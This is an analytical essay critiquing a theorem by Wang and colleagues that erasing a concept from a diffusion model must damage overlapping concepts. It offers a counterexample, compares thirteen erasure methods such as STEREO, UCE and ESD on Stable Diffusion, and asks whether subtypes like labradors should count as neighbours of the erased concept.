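Nobody can compute these volumes directly, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ from samples. They use the same 50 sentences for every concept and change only the concept's name. For each target, they consider ten related concepts and keep those whose average activations are closest to the target's as its neighbours. The estimate is the share of the target's 50 activation vectors that lie within r of any neighbour's vector, where r is the median distance between two of the target's own vectors. This gives 0.27 for castle, 0.77 for cat, 0.81 for horse, 0.82 for bear and 0.89 for dog.

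The values depend on the step and layer at which they are measured. Castle scores 0.77 at step 10 of 50 and 0.20 at step 40. Across six layers, its score is between 0 and 0.39. The ranking of the concepts is more stable.

### The theorem

Suppose that after the edit, the model draws a horse with probability at most ε on any prompt. Let D be the average distance by which the edit moves the activations for prompts about other concepts. The theorem states that

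D ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

where L limits how fast pictures can change with activations. With κ = 0.81, ε = 0.05 and L = 0.174, the average movement would have to be at least 4.4.

The theorem has two assumptions:

- *Smoothness*: if two activations are a distance d apart, the probabilities of drawing any given concept differ by at most L · d. This applies to two prompts, and also to one prompt before and after the edit.
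- *Minimum displacement*: a successful edit moves every activation in the target's region by at least some distance Δ.

The proof starts with a prompt that always produced a horse before erasure. Erasure lowers that probability from 1 to at most ε, so by smoothness the prompt's activation must move by at least (1 − ε)/L. In the proof's second step, a share κ of the horse's region also belongs to other concepts, so at least a share κ of the prompts about other concepts must move as far. Multiplying κ by (1 − ε)/L gives the bound.

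Wang and colleagues tested smoothness by changing prompts in four ways, from swapping in a synonym to naming an unrelated concept. An L of 0.174 was enough for every one of the hundreds of prompt pairs. But some L will fit any finite set of distinct activations. These pairs also all came from the original model, whereas the proof compares the original model with the edited one.

The smoothness condition also excludes any edit that acts only after the chosen layer, because such an edit changes the pictures without changing the activations at that layer. SEOT, a method that alters the numbers representing the prompt, erased 82.6% of direct requests on average, but Wang and colleagues found that it caused no measurable change in the activations at one later cross-attention layer.

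### From shared volume to average damage

The step from shared volume to average movement has two gaps. First, κ is a share of the horse's region, while D is an average over prompts about everything else. Suppose there are 100 other concepts with regions as large as the horse's, and only the donkey's overlaps it, covering 80% of it, so κ is 0.8. If each concept has the same number of prompts, spread evenly over its region, then 80% of donkey prompts fall in the overlap, but these are only 0.8% of the prompts in D's average, so the guaranteed average is a hundred times smaller than the theorem states.

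For this step, Wang and colleagues add an assumption called mass–volume regularity, that the share of prompts in the overlap is at least κ. They say it holds when prompts are spread roughly evenly over each region, but the donkey example meets that condition and still violates the assumption.

Their own measurements are also a poor fit for the average the theorem requires. After a method called STEREO had erased horses, activations moved by about 9.0 for ponies, donkeys and deer but only 2.1 for castles and cars. With L = 0.174 and 7.5% of indirect prompts still producing a horse, the theorem requires an average movement of 4.3 across all other concepts. To reach that average, about a third of them would have to move as much as ponies, donkeys and deer if the rest moved as little as castles and cars. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found instead that erasing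 a concept mainly affects a few related ones.

The second gap comes from the margin r. A donkey prompt that never gave a horse already satisfies the requirement, so erasing horses need not affect it. Wang and colleagues argue by continuity that it must, because the prompt's activation is close to those of horses. But under their smoothness assumption, if one prompt always gives a horse and another never does, the two activations are at least 1/L apart, which is far enough for an edit to fade from the required strength to nothing.

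A small example contradicts the theorem. Suppose the activation is a single number, with donkey prompts at 0, horse prompts at 1, and both L and r equal to 1. The horse's region runs from 0 to 2 and the donkey's from −1 to 1, so κ is 0.5. According to the theorem, erasing the horse completely must move the donkey prompts by at least 0.5. But an edit can move the horse prompts to 0 and leave the donkey prompts where they are. The model then draws a donkey when asked for a horse, and its donkeys are as good as before. The example satisfies both assumptions and mass–volume regularity, so the theorem doesn't follow from them. It also refutes the corollary that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible whenever κ is above zero.

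The argument does work for mares. A prompt for a mare gives a horse, so erasing horses has to change what it produces.

Even a valid lower bound on movement would not give a lower bound on damage, because smoothness limits how much a picture can change for a given movement but sets no minimum change. For example, a model retrained from different random weights could have completely different activations for donkeys and still draw them well.

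The bound would not follow from shared weights alone. Two concepts can use all the same weights and still produce activations that are far apart, in which case κ is zero. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that because a model has limited capacity, erasing a concept must change weights that other prompts also use. But the effect on those prompts depends on how the changes combine, and changes to several shared weights can cancel out.

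### Thirteen methods compared

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues erased each of the five targets from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and used an image classifier to give each new picture one of 65 labels. The neighbour score is the classifier's accuracy on pictures of neighbouring concepts, as a percentage of its accuracy before the erasure.

| Method | Direct requests erased | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
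| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 85.1 |
| ESD | 80.7% | 80.6 |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4 |
| EDiff | 79.4% | 73.4 |
| CPE | 99.6% | 71.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | 91.4% | 64.7 |
| SAeUron (without castle) | 78.4% | 59.0 |
| SLD | 99.6% | 58.8 |
| SalUn | 93.7% | 58.4 |
| RECE | 99.4% | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0 |

No method erased more than 90% of direct requests and also kept a neighbour score above 80. On indirect prompts, such as the one about the jockey, the original model drew the target 58.7% of the time. SEOT reduced this to 24.5% and STEREO to 3.5%. (STEREO's results for the separate targets average 98.5% on direct requests, slightly less than the 99.8% in the summary.)

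However, much of the damage STEREO caused was avoidable. RECE left only 3.0% indirect recovery, less than STEREO, and its neighbour score was three times as high. STEREO's losses therefore come more from its own method than from any limit.

STEREO's neighbour score fell steadily as κ rose, from 32.0 for castle to 1.8 for dog. ESD's score showed no such pattern. It was highest, at 93.5, for dog, which had the highest κ, although erasure worked on only 75% of direct requests for dogs.

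Wang and colleagues also measured how far STEREO moved the neighbours' activations. The distance rose almost in proportion to κ, so the L implied by the theorem stayed between 0.0032 and 0.0035 for all five targets. They take this as a sign that STEREO operates at the bound. But they measured κ in a middle layer and the movement in a later one, while the theorem requires both to come from the same layer. With their κ values for the later layer, the implied L varies more than threefold, from 0.0015 to 0.0050.

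The conflict between erasing and preserving also appears in the newer model FLUX, where ESD reduced the neighbour score to between 36 and 41 while unrelated concepts stayed above 95. Wang and colleagues could not test the role of κ there, because their estimate was close to 1 even for airplanes and teapots. *HOSE* (2026), a more recent erasure method, only partly erased cassette players, and its removal of the tench, a fish, made the model worse at some unrelated classes.

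### Is a labrador a neighbour of a dog?

The neighbour score counts puppies and labradors as concepts to preserve when erasing dogs, but someone who wants a model without dogs would presumably want both gone. The table separates neighbours that are kinds or parts of the target from the other neighbours. The ceiling is the score a method would get if it removed all the kinds and parts and left all the other neighbours intact.

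| Target | Kinds or parts of the target | Other neighbours | Ceiling | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | keep | fortress, palace, citadel, manor, cathedral | 83 | 32.0 |
| Cat | kitten | lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 80 | 27.6 |
| Horse | pony, mare, stallion, foal | donkey, zebra, mule | 43 | 14.7 |
| Bear | grizzly, polar bear, panda, cub | koala | 20 | 13.8 |
| Dog | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | none | 0 | 1.8 |

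STEREO's worst result, on dogs, is therefore almost ideal if the goal is complete erasure. ESD's 93.5 means the model still drew puppies and labradors nearly as well as before. The erasure score has the matching flaw, because the dog counts as erased if a request for a dog produces a picture that the classifier labels "labrador".

STEREO also harmed genuine neighbours. Even if it had erased every pony, mare, stallion and foal, a total score of 14.7 means that donkeys, zebras and mules averaged at most 34. The same calculation gives at most 38 for the castle's other neighbours, 35 for the cat's, and 69 for the koala, the bear's only other neighbour. The limits for castle, cat and horse barely differ, although κ is about a third as large for castle as for the other two. The decline in STEREO's scores may therefore come largely from the growing share of neighbours it was right to remove.

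Five further targets complicate this explanation. For snake, fish and tree, all the neighbours are kinds of the target (cobras, salmon, oaks), so the ceiling is zero, but STEREO scored between 23 and 27. Across all ten targets, STEREO's neighbour score has a rank correlation of −0.81 with κ. Overlap in activations seems to predict how far its erasure spreads, but not whether the spread is wanted.

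The estimate of κ has the same ambiguity. Mares alone cover 78% of the horse's sampled activations, compared with 41% for donkeys, 30% for zebras and 22% for mules. If only the last three were used as neighbours, κ for horse would be between 0.41 and 0.81. The neighbours used to estimate κ for dog are all dogs.

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, score the kinds the opposite way, counting it as a failure if the model still produces a car after "vehicle" is erased. In seven of their eleven groups of objects, the kinds still appeared more than 80% of the time with all six methods they tested. Accuracy on concepts that should have survived fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, and it fell most for those closest to the erased concept.

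Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner comparison in *Erasing More Than Intended?*. When they erase "dog", the generator should stop producing puppies, beagles and poodles but still produce wolves and foxes. When they erase "horse", it should still produce donkeys and mules. The table shows how often a classifier recognised each group, averaged over ten animals.

| Method | Erased animal | Its kinds | Similar animals |
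|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% |

The damage to similar animals was about 20 points for every method except UCE, which also erased the least. But among the other four, more thorough erasure did not do more damage. Receler left far fewer of the unwanted kinds than ESD and did the same damage.

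A different experiment by Amara and colleagues supports a real trade-off. While erasing cats, they added similar animals, such as tigers and panthers, to the retain set one by one. The pictures of those animals improved but stayed below their original quality, and the model gradually began generating cats again. The evidence is a set of example pictures, and better methods might still avoid the conflict.

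Erasing a concept can also damage concepts that appear alongside it, even if they don't resemble it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, report that erasing nudity can stop a model from drawing people. Erasing horses could likewise stop a model from drawing jockeys. The indirect test of Wang and colleagues would miss this because it records only whether a horse appears, so a model passes whether it draws a jockey without a horse or can no longer draw jockeys at all.
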